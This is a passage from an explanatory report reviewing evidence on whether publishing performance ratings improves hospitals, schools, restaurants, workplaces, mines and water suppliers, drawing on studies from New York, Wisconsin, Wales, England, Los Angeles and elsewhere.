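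Patients could already guess something about a surgeon's results from the surgeon's hospital, fees and years of experience. The researchers estimated how much of each surgeon's death rate these features predicted and treated the rest as new information for patients. Before publication, this unpredicted part had no significant effect on which surgeon a patient went to. Afterwards, each percentage point of mortality above the predicted rate lowered the odds that a patient would go to that surgeon by 6 percent.

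Not everyone benefited. Patients from less educated neighbourhoods became more likely to end up with surgeons who would have been expected to have poor results. Mukamel and colleagues suspect that better-informed patients had filled the good surgeons' schedules. If so, the selection pathway saves fewer lives than it seems to, because each patient who moves to a safer surgeon may take another patient's place.

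Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found a similar shift of patients between New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. A hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10 percent of an average hospital's volume, in the year after the state first flagged it for a high death rate. After that year the loss was no longer statistically significant. Hospitals flagged for low death rates did not gain a detectable number of patients.

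The entire loss came from patients who were less severely ill. They usually have more time to compare hospitals, which suggests that they or their doctors chose to go elsewhere. But Cutler and colleagues could not rule out that surgeons at the flagged hospitals had cut back or left, taking their routine cases with them.

*The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, by Jha and Epstein (2006), found no link between performance and later changes in market share, even though the ratings were useful. Patients who went to a top-rated hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who went to one in the bottom quarter.

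These findings conflict less than they seem to. A rating can change where patients go only if they or their doctors learn something new from it. The information is newest in a first report, which Mukamel and colleagues studied, or just after a hospital is first flagged for poor performance, which Cutler and colleagues studied. Jha and Epstein tested whether market share followed performance in general, and such a test could easily miss a brief effect on a few hospitals.

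The market-share studies are also consistent with the survey of patients, because a hospital can lose a tenth of its patients even if the other nine-tenths have never heard of the ratings. In a survey that Mukamel and colleagues cite, 38 percent of New York cardiologists said the reports affected their referrals. That minority would be more than enough to cause a loss of that size.

Hibbard and colleagues found no shift of patients between hospitals in Wisconsin, but they could easily have missed one. They had data on 2,234 stays across 24 hospitals and two years, or about 47 per hospital per year, so a 10 percent loss at a typical hospital would have been about five stays a year.

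### Planned and emergency treatment

People who plan their treatment should be able to use ratings more than people who arrive in an ambulance. Oddleifson, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share*, tested this with the ratings on Medicare's national website. For hip and knee replacements, which are mostly planned, each additional percentage point in a hospital's complication rate was associated with a market share 4.2 points lower. For heart attacks, each additional point in the readmission rate was associated with a share 1.7 points lower, while the death rate had no significant association with share. Death and readmission rates after bypass surgery had no significant association with share either, perhaps because few hospitals offer it.

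These figures overstate the contrast, because heart attack readmission rates vary more between hospitals than complication rates do. The predicted difference in share between a hospital at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th is about 3 points for joint replacement and 2.4 for heart attacks.

Few heart attack patients choose their hospital, so any association among them is also odd. Something other than choice probably connects quality with size. For example, surgeons who do more hip replacements may get better at them. The study compared hospitals at one time and did not test what happened when ratings appeared, as Oddleifson and colleagues acknowledge. Its results fit the idea that selection works better for planned care, but they are not strong evidence for it.

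### What publicity added in Wisconsin

About nine months after the QualityCounts report on Wisconsin hospitals came out, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, surveyed chief executives, medical directors and quality directors. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share, and they had little reason to fear losing patients.

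The researchers also asked what each hospital was doing to improve care in the areas the report covered. They checked the scores again two years after publication. Childbirth is the most informative area because many hospitals started with poor scores.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in childbirth care (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
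| Average number of improvement activities in heart care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in childbirth care that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in childbirth care that were still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

Heavy bleeding after delivery was a major cause of the low scores. Hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own results as hospitals whose reports were made public, yet most of the low scorers with private reports were doing nothing about the bleeding.

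The last row is the most important because it deals with regression to the mean. Seven of the eight low scorers whose results were published improved, but two or three of the eight would probably have improved without publicity, since more than a third of the low scorers that received no report did. Private feedback seems to have made almost no difference to the low scorers.

Since the researchers did not assign hospitals to public reporting at random, those whose results were published might just have been keener to improve. But all three groups put similar effort into matters outside the report, such as pain control and preventing falls, which counts against that explanation. A more worrying possibility is that the hospitals were responding to the Alliance as a customer, since it both published the report and bought care from all of them. A bad rating from the Alliance might have worried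 them more than the same rating from a newspaper.

Managers at the publicly rated hospitals trusted the data less than managers elsewhere, and those with the lowest scores trusted it least. They still did the most to improve. This fits poorly with the theory that hospitals change because their managers learn of a problem and take professional pride in fixing it. Embarrassment fits better, since a manager can be embarrassed by a rating he or she thinks is wrong.

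Some of the improvement may have come from changes in coding rather than in care. When the researchers asked managers at the public hospitals how their scores would rise, 62 percent mentioned work on quality, but 15 percent expected improvement only from coding. Still, the nine public hospitals whose childbirth ratings rose had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, compared with 2.6 at the ten whose ratings stayed the same.

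The case for publicity weakened when Hibbard and colleagues took hospital size into account. Hospitals with public reports and those with private reports then improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. This result was due to one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. When the researchers left it out, the public group had again clearly improved the most. But excluding a hospital because it got worse is not a fair way to test whether publicity makes hospitals better. It is safer to conclude that publicity helped most of the low-scoring hospitals and that its effect on the average patient is uncertain.

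In Ontario, by contrast, publication brought no further fall in deaths. But Ontario's hospitals had already received private feedback for years, whereas Wisconsin's got feedback and publicity together. Hospitals also have limited capacity to respond. The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research, reports that physician groups in a later Wisconsin scheme said they could act on only some of the published measures and had to choose which to prioritise.

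### Surgeons who learned they were worse than they thought

Kolstad tried to measure how much of the improvement among Pennsylvania's bypass surgeons came from fear of losing business. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, so the risk adjustment was the new information in the report. Kolstad therefore used the difference between a surgeon's adjusted and raw death rates to measure how much that surgeon learned from the report.

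This difference did not predict whether a surgeon later gained or lost patients. So if surgeons who learned more also improved more, losing patients was probably not the reason.

To estimate the effect of business separately, he modelled how patients chose among nearby surgeons before and after the reports. He then calculated how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose, which depended on local competition and how strongly local patients responded to ratings.

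The average risk-adjusted death rate was 3.42 percent in 1994–95. Kolstad estimated that by 2000 the profit motive had lowered it by 0.12 percentage points and the response to new information by 0.45, nearly four times as much.

The ratio is less precise than it sounds, because surgeons who have had bad luck also tend to show a large difference between their two rates, and they would improve anyway. When Kolstad allowed for each surgeon's starting death rate, the extra improvement among those with the worst news shrank from about 2.5 points to about 0.6. He also checked whether these surgeons had switched to healthier patients and found that, if anything, their patients were recorded as sicker. This suggests that the surgeons were not avoiding high-risk patients, but more generous coding of patients' illnesses would produce the same result.

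Kolstad calls the larger response "intrinsic", a word he uses for every motive other than money, including both a surgeon's private wish to do well and the wish not to look bad in front of colleagues. He suggests that public release matters less if surgeons respond to information about their peers, but his data cannot show this, because every surgeon received the information and the publicity together. His estimate and the Wisconsin results together suggest that money was not the main motive, but they do not show how much of the rest of the response depends on other people seeing the results.

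### When the worst-rated surgeons leave

Kolstad's estimates cover only surgeons who were still operating in 2000, so they exclude any gain from surgeons leaving. In New York, the worst-rated surgeons were more likely than others to leave after each report.

If the departing surgeons' patients then went to better surgeons, average care improved even though no surgeon got better and no patient compared ratings. For a hospital, this is the change pathway, because the hospital has replaced a member of staff. It should count as improvement as long as the surgeons who left really were worse.

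Some of the low-rated surgeons who stopped operating in New York were probably competent but unlucky, or had taken unusually hard cases that risk adjustment did not fully capture. If surgeons who take the hardest cases leave, the sickest patients could find nobody willing to operate on them. And if a less skilled surgeon moves to another state, patients there face the risk that New York's patients avoid.

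The reports were also not the only reason that surgeons left. In Pennsylvania, Kolstad found that departures were especially common among both the worst-rated and the best-rated surgeons, and shame cannot explain why the best-rated ones left.

Cutler and colleagues found that the risk-adjusted death rate at New York hospitals fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after a hospital was first flagged for poor results, from an average of 3.8 percent beforehand. Part of the fall could be because some surgeons left or because those who stayed made more effort. Regression to the mean probably explains some of it too.

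### What the reviews conclude

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published *Can the public release of performance data in health care* in 2018. The review accepted only trials and the stronger kinds of before-and-after study. It covers just 12 studies. Eight are from the United States, and four of the 12 were randomised trials.

The reviewers found that publication may make little or no difference to which services patients use, what doctors and hospitals decide, or how well providers perform. The finding on provider performance comes from one study of 82 providers. Publication may slightly improve some patient outcomes, based on five studies. The reviewers rated all of this evidence as low-certainty. They found no eligible evidence on harm, though Dranove and colleagues had reported some harm fifteen years earlier.

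Patients' outcomes might improve even though neither patients nor providers seem to do anything differently. This mismatch most likely arises because different studies measured different things. The 12 studies covered subjects from heart attacks to hip replacements and formats from posters to mailed reports, and their results disagreed. Cochrane declined to pool them and called the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

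Prang and colleagues later reviewed 45 studies published between 2000 and 2020 and were more positive. Most of the studies reported benefits, both in the choice of provider and in efforts to improve quality, and the reviewers judged the evidence to be moderate. Cochrane's objection still applies, because these studies also differed in what was published, about whom and in what form. The later review makes it more plausible that publication has some effect, but does not establish how large that effect is.

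### Which pathway matters more, and where

Most of the measured effect appears to come from rated organisations improving their own work rather than from the public choosing better ones. Kolstad's ratio supports this, as do the Wisconsin hospitals that improved without expecting to lose patients. An earlier review by the Health Foundation, a British charity, also found that publishing outcomes can prompt hospitals to change but has little effect on which provider people choose. However, most of this evidence comes from heart surgery and childbirth, where patients are often short of time or tied to a hospital by their doctor.

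People's choice of provider should matter more where they can plan ahead, have several providers within reach and learn something new from the ratings. Hip replacement and nursing home care may meet these conditions, and in the United States, nursing home residents did shift towards homes with more stars. Even in these markets, people can choose the better providers only if those providers have room.

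How a report should be designed depends on who mainly responds to it. Kolstad argues that if surgeons are the real audience, adding clinical detail may be better than simplifying, which is the usual approach. Hibbard and colleagues credit much of the response in Wisconsin to a ranking so simple that anyone could see which hospitals had done badly. The two approaches can be combined, as in Wisconsin, where the publicly rated hospitals also received detailed private reports.

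## What happened when Wales abolished league tables and England kept them?

Wales offers a rare chance to see what publicity adds, because it stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results but left most of the rest of the system in place. From 1992, England and Wales both published yearly tables of each state secondary school's results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Newspapers turned these into league tables, usually ranking schools by the share of pupils with at least five passes at grade C or above. In July 2001 the new devolved government in Wales announced that it would stop publishing the tables, which it said neither teachers nor the public supported, while England continued to publish them.

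Pupils in both countries still followed much the same curriculum and sat comparable exams, and inspectors visited their schools at least every six years. Welsh local authorities continued to collect each school's results and challenge schools about them in private.

When Wales abolished league tables, it lost an official comparison that newspapers could easily print. Parents could still find a school's results, because schools had to print them in their prospectuses and the government kept figures for individual schools on its website. But five of Cardiff's 17 secondary schools did not give their latest headline result online or in their annual report, and those five had scored well below the local average.

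### A loss of almost two grades per pupil

In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) used difference-in-differences to compare exam results from 2000 and 2001 with those from 2004 to 2008. They left out 2002 and 2003 because pupils taking exams in those years had chosen their courses before the announcement. They paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 English ones that had similar results, poverty, ethnic mix, spending and surroundings.

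| Paired schools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average GCSE points per pupil, England | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Average GCSE points per pupil, Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| Pupils with five good passes, England | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 points |
| Pupils with five good passes, Wales | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 points |

After the researchers adjusted for how each year group had scored at 14, and for changes in schools' intake and spending, the estimated loss in Wales was 1.92 GCSE points per pupil. A point is one grade in one subject, so this is roughly equal to a pupil dropping one grade in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

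Welsh results rose, but more slowly than English ones, so Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013) add the words "relative to England" to the main finding in the abstract of the journal version. The size of the loss is also uncertain. A school's results in one year resemble its results in the next, so treating each year as independent evidence makes an estimate look too precise. When Burgess and colleagues averaged the years into one period before abolition and one after, the estimated loss shrank to 1.2 grades, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.4.

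### The poorest schools lost most

The researchers divided schools into quarters in two ways, by pupils' earlier test scores and by the share of pupils poor enough to get free school meals. The results were almost identical.

| Quarter of schools | Grades lost per pupil, by earlier scores | Grades lost per pupil, by poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring / least poor | 0.7 (could be chance) | 0.7 (could be chance) |
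| Next quarter | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Next quarter | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lowest-scoring / poorest | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Schools at the top of the old league tables also showed no detectable loss. Burgess and colleagues point out that local people know which schools these are, and that the schools usually have more applicants than places, so they have little to lose or gain from league tables.

Burgess and colleagues think the loss in Wales is more likely to have come from headteachers no longer facing public shaming than from the selection pathway, in which weaker schools improve to attract parents. If the selection pathway had been responsible, the loss should have been largest where schools compete for pupils, but it was about the same whether a school had many rivals nearby or few. Much of Wales is also too rural for parents to have much choice. The shaming explanation fits what managers of low-rated hospitals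 in Wisconsin said about their own motives.

Burgess and colleagues found no increase in mixing between rich and poor children, or between children of different abilities, after Wales abolished league tables. In one analysis, they found a hint that Welsh schools had become slightly more divided. Critics of the tables had expected rich and poor children to mix more, reasoning that better-off parents used the tables to find the best schools.

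### Could something else have held Wales back?

Differences in spending appear to explain little of the estimated loss. Over the whole period, the English schools in the paired sample spent about £430 a year more per pupil than the Welsh ones, but adjusting for spending, intake and local competition only reduced the estimate from 2.3 grades to 1.9.

New qualifications are harder to rule out as an explanation for Wales's loss relative to England. The loss was close to zero in 2004, then 2.1 grades in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008. It opened up in 2005, when England introduced new vocational qualifications that counted towards GCSE points, and began to narrow in 2007, when Wales did the same.

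Burgess and colleagues reply that these courses replaced older ones that also counted, and that in 2006 they supplied only 4.3 percent of a mid-ranking English pupil's points. But the whole estimated loss is only about 4.5 percent of the average Welsh score, so the new courses could explain it if pupils would have earned almost none of those points on the older courses. Weaker pupils relied on the new courses most, yet schools with above-average pupils lost about as much as schools with somewhat below-average ones. The new courses may well account for some of the 2006 peak, but probably not for the whole gap.

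Schools in England might also have kept teaching to the test while those in Wales stopped. If English schools had concentrated on pupils just below a grade C, the share with five good passes should have risen much more than the average score. The two measures moved by about the same amount relative to their usual spread between schools, which counts against that kind of gaming. This does not rule out a broader narrowing of education, since both measures come from the same exams. *It is perilous to say league tables improve results*, a commentary in the teachers' magazine Tes, objected that the researchers had shown improvement on certain exam measures but written as if schools had improved in general. Burgess and colleagues concede that they have no data on wider aims or on teachers' morale.

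They also looked at primary schools, where neither country changed its policy on tables. Welsh primary schools seemed to improve a great deal compared with English ones, which makes it less likely that devolution damaged Welsh education generally. But such a large change is odd when the policy on tables stayed the same. The researchers suspect that the teacher assessments they had to use for some of these years were not comparable between the two countries.

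Only one country abolished its tables, and no adjustment can remove that weakness. Anything else that affected only Welsh secondary schools after 2001 would look like an effect of the abolition. Even so, this is better evidence about publicity than anything from New York, because Welsh schools still received private feedback after the publicity ended.

### Hospital waiting lists

The two countries' hospital policies also diverged, with England's becoming much harsher than before. In 2001 England introduced star ratings for hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals), based mainly on nine key targets, six of them for waiting times. The longest wait the government would accept for a planned operation fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*.

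Wales also had waiting-time targets, but treated them more as aspirations. In 2003–04 it gave its trusts 104 targets of various kinds, with no clear order of priority, and let some trusts miss the waiting-time targets without telling the public. Managers believed that trusts that failed would get extra money.

*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) counted the patients on each trust's waiting list at the end of every quarter from June 1999 to March 2006, sorted by how long they had waited so far. England and Wales raised health spending at a similar rate in these years. The paper estimated that at a typical English trust, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets each cut the number of patients waiting beyond the limit to zero. The nine-month target cut the number who had waited nine to 12 months by 67 percent, and some trusts had started clearing that group before the target took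 effect.

England reduced its longest waits partly by making other patients wait longer. If hospitals had only done extra operations on people who had waited more than a year, the number who had waited between three and nine months should have stayed the same, but it rose after the 18- and 15-month targets came in. Besley and colleagues concluded that hospitals had moved long waiters to the front of the queue and left others waiting until they too came close to the limit. They estimated that without this reordering the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

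Treating people in the order they joined a waiting list may be reasonable, but it does harm if the patients pushed back needed treatment sooner. Besley and colleagues summarise a comparison of England with Scotland by Carol Propper and her co-authors, which found no evidence that English hospitals had reordered their lists. It did find that some hospitals had taken patients off the lists, but there was no sign that this had damaged anyone's health, and death rates improved in England compared with Scotland. The two teams disagree about whether English hospitals reordered their lists, but both found that long waits fell much faster in England.

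The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* summarises a 2013 article in which Bevan and Wilson combined the school and hospital comparisons and argued that naming and shaming had worked in both. Their article draws on these two studies, so it should not count as a third piece of evidence.

### Ambulances

England and Wales set their ambulance services the same target, to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes by 2001. England added ambulance services to the star ratings in 2002. Bevan and Hamblin report that three of 32 English services met the target in the year to March 2001, 13 of 31 did a year later, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales missed the target and then lowered it, to 65 percent in 2004 and 60 percent in 2005. In England, a service that reached less than 65 percent of these calls in time would have received no stars.

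English ambulance services improved on what the ratings weighted most, getting much faster at reaching the most urgent calls. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less serious calls, and just one service reached 75 percent of those within eight minutes in each of the five years. A slower target for these calls carried less weight, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later. Differences between England and Wales cannot explain this pattern, because it occurred within England. It is also a reason to be wary of the headline improvement, since the services recorded their own response times and inspectors raised concerns about how they were responding to the targets.

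### Was it the publicity or the sackings?

The star ratings carried a real threat of dismissal. Twelve hospital trusts received no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Because the sanctions differed between services, the three comparisons between England and Wales test different things.

| | Schools | Hospital waits | Ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What England published | Official performance tables | Star ratings | Star ratings |
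| What people in Wales could still see | Each school's own results | Likely waits by hospital and specialist | Response times for Wales and, from 2001, its three regions |
| What poor performers in England risked | Bad press, fewer pupils and less funding | Bad press and dismissal of the chief executive | Bad press and dismissal of the chief executive |
| What poor performers in Wales could expect | Private challenge from the local authority | Extra money, or so managers believed | A lower target |

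Only the school comparison comes close to isolating the effect of publicity. In the hospital comparison, England punished failure while Wales seemed to reward it, so the gap between them is wider than it would be between England and a country that did neither. Besley and colleagues credit targets "combined with real sanctions for hospital chief executives". Bevan and Hamblin put more stress on reputation, but say that the role of threats to managers' jobs needs further research.

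The publicity reportedly hurt some people who were in no danger of dismissal. At one hospital with no stars, nurses asked for changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street over the rating. Trusts with few stars also found it harder to recruit.

On the other hand, publishing results without a rating seems to have achieved little. England had published each ambulance service's performance against the new targets since 1998–99, but hardly any services met the eight-minute target until star ratings began. Some may still have been working towards the March 2001 deadline, but they improved much faster afterwards.

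Scotland published death and readmission rates for its hospitals for years but insisted that the figures were not a league table. According to Bevan and Hamblin, hospital staff rarely used them. The figures were also hard to understand and poorly adjusted for how ill patients were, so the lack of shaming may not be the only reason they failed. Still, publicity in England probably helped mostly when people could easily see who had failed, and the threat of dismissal probably explains much of the remaining improvement in hospitals and ambulance services.

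### League tables return

Wales went back to grading its secondary schools in 2011, when it sorted them into five published bands. It later replaced the bands with colour-coded categories, which it has since dropped.

England brought back rankings for the health service in September 2025. NHS England, which oversees the service, publishes the tables every quarter and sorts trusts into broad groups called segments. Its *NHS Oversight Framework* sets out a scheme much like the star ratings, in which trusts that persistently perform poorly get prompt intervention and the best may get more freedom. The Nuffield Trust, a think tank, complained in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the rankings leave out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival.

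It is too early to say whether the new tables have improved care. Between the second and third quarters of 2025/26, 34 trusts changed segment for reasons other than a separate financial rule, but NHS England warned that such moves do not necessarily reflect a change in performance. It expects to have its first year-on-year figures in 2026/27.

*‘Rating the rankings’* (2026), by the consultancy CEPA, assesses the first year of England's rankings for general hospitals. Its dashboard re-ranks the hospitals after allowing for structural differences or using only the measures closest to patients. This can show how much a hospital's position depends on the method, but finding out whether the rankings changed anything requires a comparison with hospitals outside them. Every trust in England entered the rankings together, so researchers may again have to use Wales or Scotland for comparison, and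 they will again find it hard to separate the effect of the rankings from that of the interventions that come with them.

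## What happens when regulators publish their own inspection findings?

England's star ratings combined publicity with the threat of dismissal. The effect of publicity is easier to study where a government starts publishing the results of inspections it has already been doing for years, as Los Angeles County did with its restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county's board had voted to put inspection grades in restaurant windows.

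Starting on 16 January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card at the end of its next inspection. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card, and by the end of the year about 80 percent of restaurants were in cities that did.

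### Diners paid attention to the grades

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, the year the county introduced hygiene grade cards. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90, but the county also changed its scoring rules twice, which by their estimate accounts for about ten of the 15 points. They credit the cards with 4.4 points where owners had to display them and 3.3 where owners could choose. The split between the cards and the rule changes is rough because the county gave cards to every restaurant it inspected, leaving no ungraded group for comparison, and because one of the rule changes came only two months after the cards.

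Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Compulsory display of the cards raised revenue by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year on average. Restaurants with a B gained 0.7 percent and those with a C lost 1 percent.

The selection pathway therefore seems to work better for restaurants than for hospitals. Diners see the card when they are choosing where to eat, and they can usually go somewhere else. Few of Pennsylvania's bypass patients had heard of the state's guide. But 81 percent of adults in New York City had seen the city's restaurant grades 18 months after grading began in 2010, according to a survey cited in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018).

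### Did fewer people get food poisoning?

Jin and Leslie's best-known finding was that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent, compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

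Ho and colleagues collected many more years of data and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before restaurant grade cards were introduced. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. By 1998, illness was already falling across Southern California as egg producers brought in testing and vaccination, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

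| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues tested the original method by applying it to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. It produced almost the same apparent effect there, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

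Jin and Leslie also used admissions for other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a comparison. Their model assumed that outside Los Angeles these followed the same trend as admissions for food-related illness, but food-related admissions fell there while the others rose. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, they estimated an effect of zero.

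Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, but suggested that the cards might have made restaurants there cleaner too.

The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out that the supposed spillover would have had to cover ten counties and 55,000 square miles. It should also have started in Los Angeles and grown gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the model shows an effect of the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

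The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 300 to 400 of these admissions a year, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an early summary of their work that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect. The standard error on their estimate of zero implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly an 18 percent fall to a 22 percent rise. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

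New York City's results have a similar weakness. Firestone and Hedberg found that after the city introduced letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. But in the surrounding counties, infections fell by 7.5 percent a year, close to the city's own 8.8 percent. They suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, which is more plausible than a spillover across Southern California, since Manhattan's population nearly doubles during the working day. The city also changed how often it inspected and raised the risk of fines when it introduced the grades, so its results are weak evidence of what publicity achieved by itself.

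### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, already inspected workplaces and fined employers that broke its rules, and in 2009 it began issuing press releases about them. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the new policy required a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, and OSHA sent it to local media and the industry's trade press.

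In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cut-off to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 fine has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first gets a press release. If the neighbours of the first workplace then improve more than those of the second, publicity is the likely reason, because the difference in fines is too small to explain it.

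Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Press releases therefore look like a cheap way to extend the reach of inspectors, but they cannot replace them, because OSHA has nothing to announce until someone has inspected a workplace.

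The improvement came at workplaces that OSHA had not named. Johnson (2017) calls this general deterrence, in which firms act to avoid future publicity of their own. Much of the research on disclosure compares organisations whose results are public with others whose results are not. If publicity also improves the second group, the comparison understates its effect. Jin and Leslie make a similar argument about spillovers, but it is stronger for workplaces because OSHA could name the neighbouring workplaces next, while restaurants in Orange County had no prospect of similar publicity.

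Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would respond. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that press releases may therefore work less well as unions and local newspapers decline. Some employers may instead have improved because they learned from the news how large OSHA's fines could be. In that case, publicity would still have caused the improvement, but by informing employers about the penalties rather than by shaming them.

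### Does it help to repeat what is already public?

American mines offer an unusually direct test of whether it matters where safety records are published. The Dodd–Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records elsewhere.

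*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. According to Woody's summary in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, apparently because of the extra safety.

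Investors may have put pressure on the companies. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by 0.39 percent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. As in the comparison of Welsh and English schools, some other change may have affected only one of the two groups.

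*Digitizing Disclosure* provides similar evidence about consumers in San Francisco. After the review website Yelp began to show the city's restaurant hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher ones. Adding a prominent warning to the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions there by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

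Customers cannot easily switch water suppliers, so drinking water is a good place to look for effects of disclosure without the selection pathway. Amendments to federal law in 1996 required American suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimates that larger utilities, which had to send the report directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

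These effects are large, given that many households probably threw the leaflet away. Larger utilities might have improved faster anyway, for instance because they could better afford new equipment. But Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, also found reductions nationwide. They found no evidence that suppliers had let less noticeable violations increase in exchange, or that the response depended on customers' politics or demographics. Water company managers may dislike having to report a violation to every household, even if customers cannot switch suppliers.

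### English schools that narrowly failed

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, has published its judgements since the early 1990s. *How should we treat under-performing schools?* (Allen and Burgess, 2012) compared secondary schools that only just failed an inspection with schools that only just passed. Schools just above and just below the pass mark should be much alike, which is the same reasoning as at OSHA's $40,000 line.

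After inspections, exam results improved more at the schools that had failed. According to the University of Bristol, the gain was about 10 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. Results also rose in compulsory subjects, so the gain did not come entirely from moving pupils to easier courses. Pupils of middle and high ability gained about equally, while weaker pupils gained little.

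Allen and Burgess described "public shame" as a "major spur" for these schools, according to Tes's *Heads spring into action after ‘failure’*. But a school that fails may also face sanctions and more frequent and intensive inspections, as Iftikhar Hussain explains in an article on the English system. OSHA's cut-off separates publicized fines from similar unpublicized ones, whereas failing an Ofsted inspection brings both publicity and intervention. Allen and Burgess's study therefore shows that failing an inspection can help a school improve, but not how much of the improvement comes from publicity.

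Munoz-Chereau and colleagues (2022) found that a poor rating could also make a school's problems worse, by starting a cycle in which the school takes in more disadvantaged pupils and loses more teachers. This is compatible with Allen and Burgess's result, which applies only to schools close to the pass mark.

The harm to staff can be far more serious. Ruth Perry, head of a primary school in Reading, killed herself in January 2023 after an inspection that would downgrade her school from "outstanding" to "inadequate". Ofsted had not yet published the report. In December 2023 a coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death, and criticised how inspectors had conducted it. Better conduct might have reduced her distress, but the campaign for reform came to focus on the prospect of a public one-word verdict.

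In September 2024 the government ended Ofsted's overall judgements of state schools. In November 2025 Ofsted began to issue report cards, which grade several areas of a school's work separately on a five-point scale and give no overall grade. Separate grades may be easier for staff to bear, but they may also weaken the pressure to improve, since publicity in Wisconsin and in England's health service seemed to work best when anyone could easily see who had failed. Allen and Burgess studied the old system, which had a clear pass mark, so their results are not enough to predict how schools will respond to the new one.

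### How publication changes inspectors

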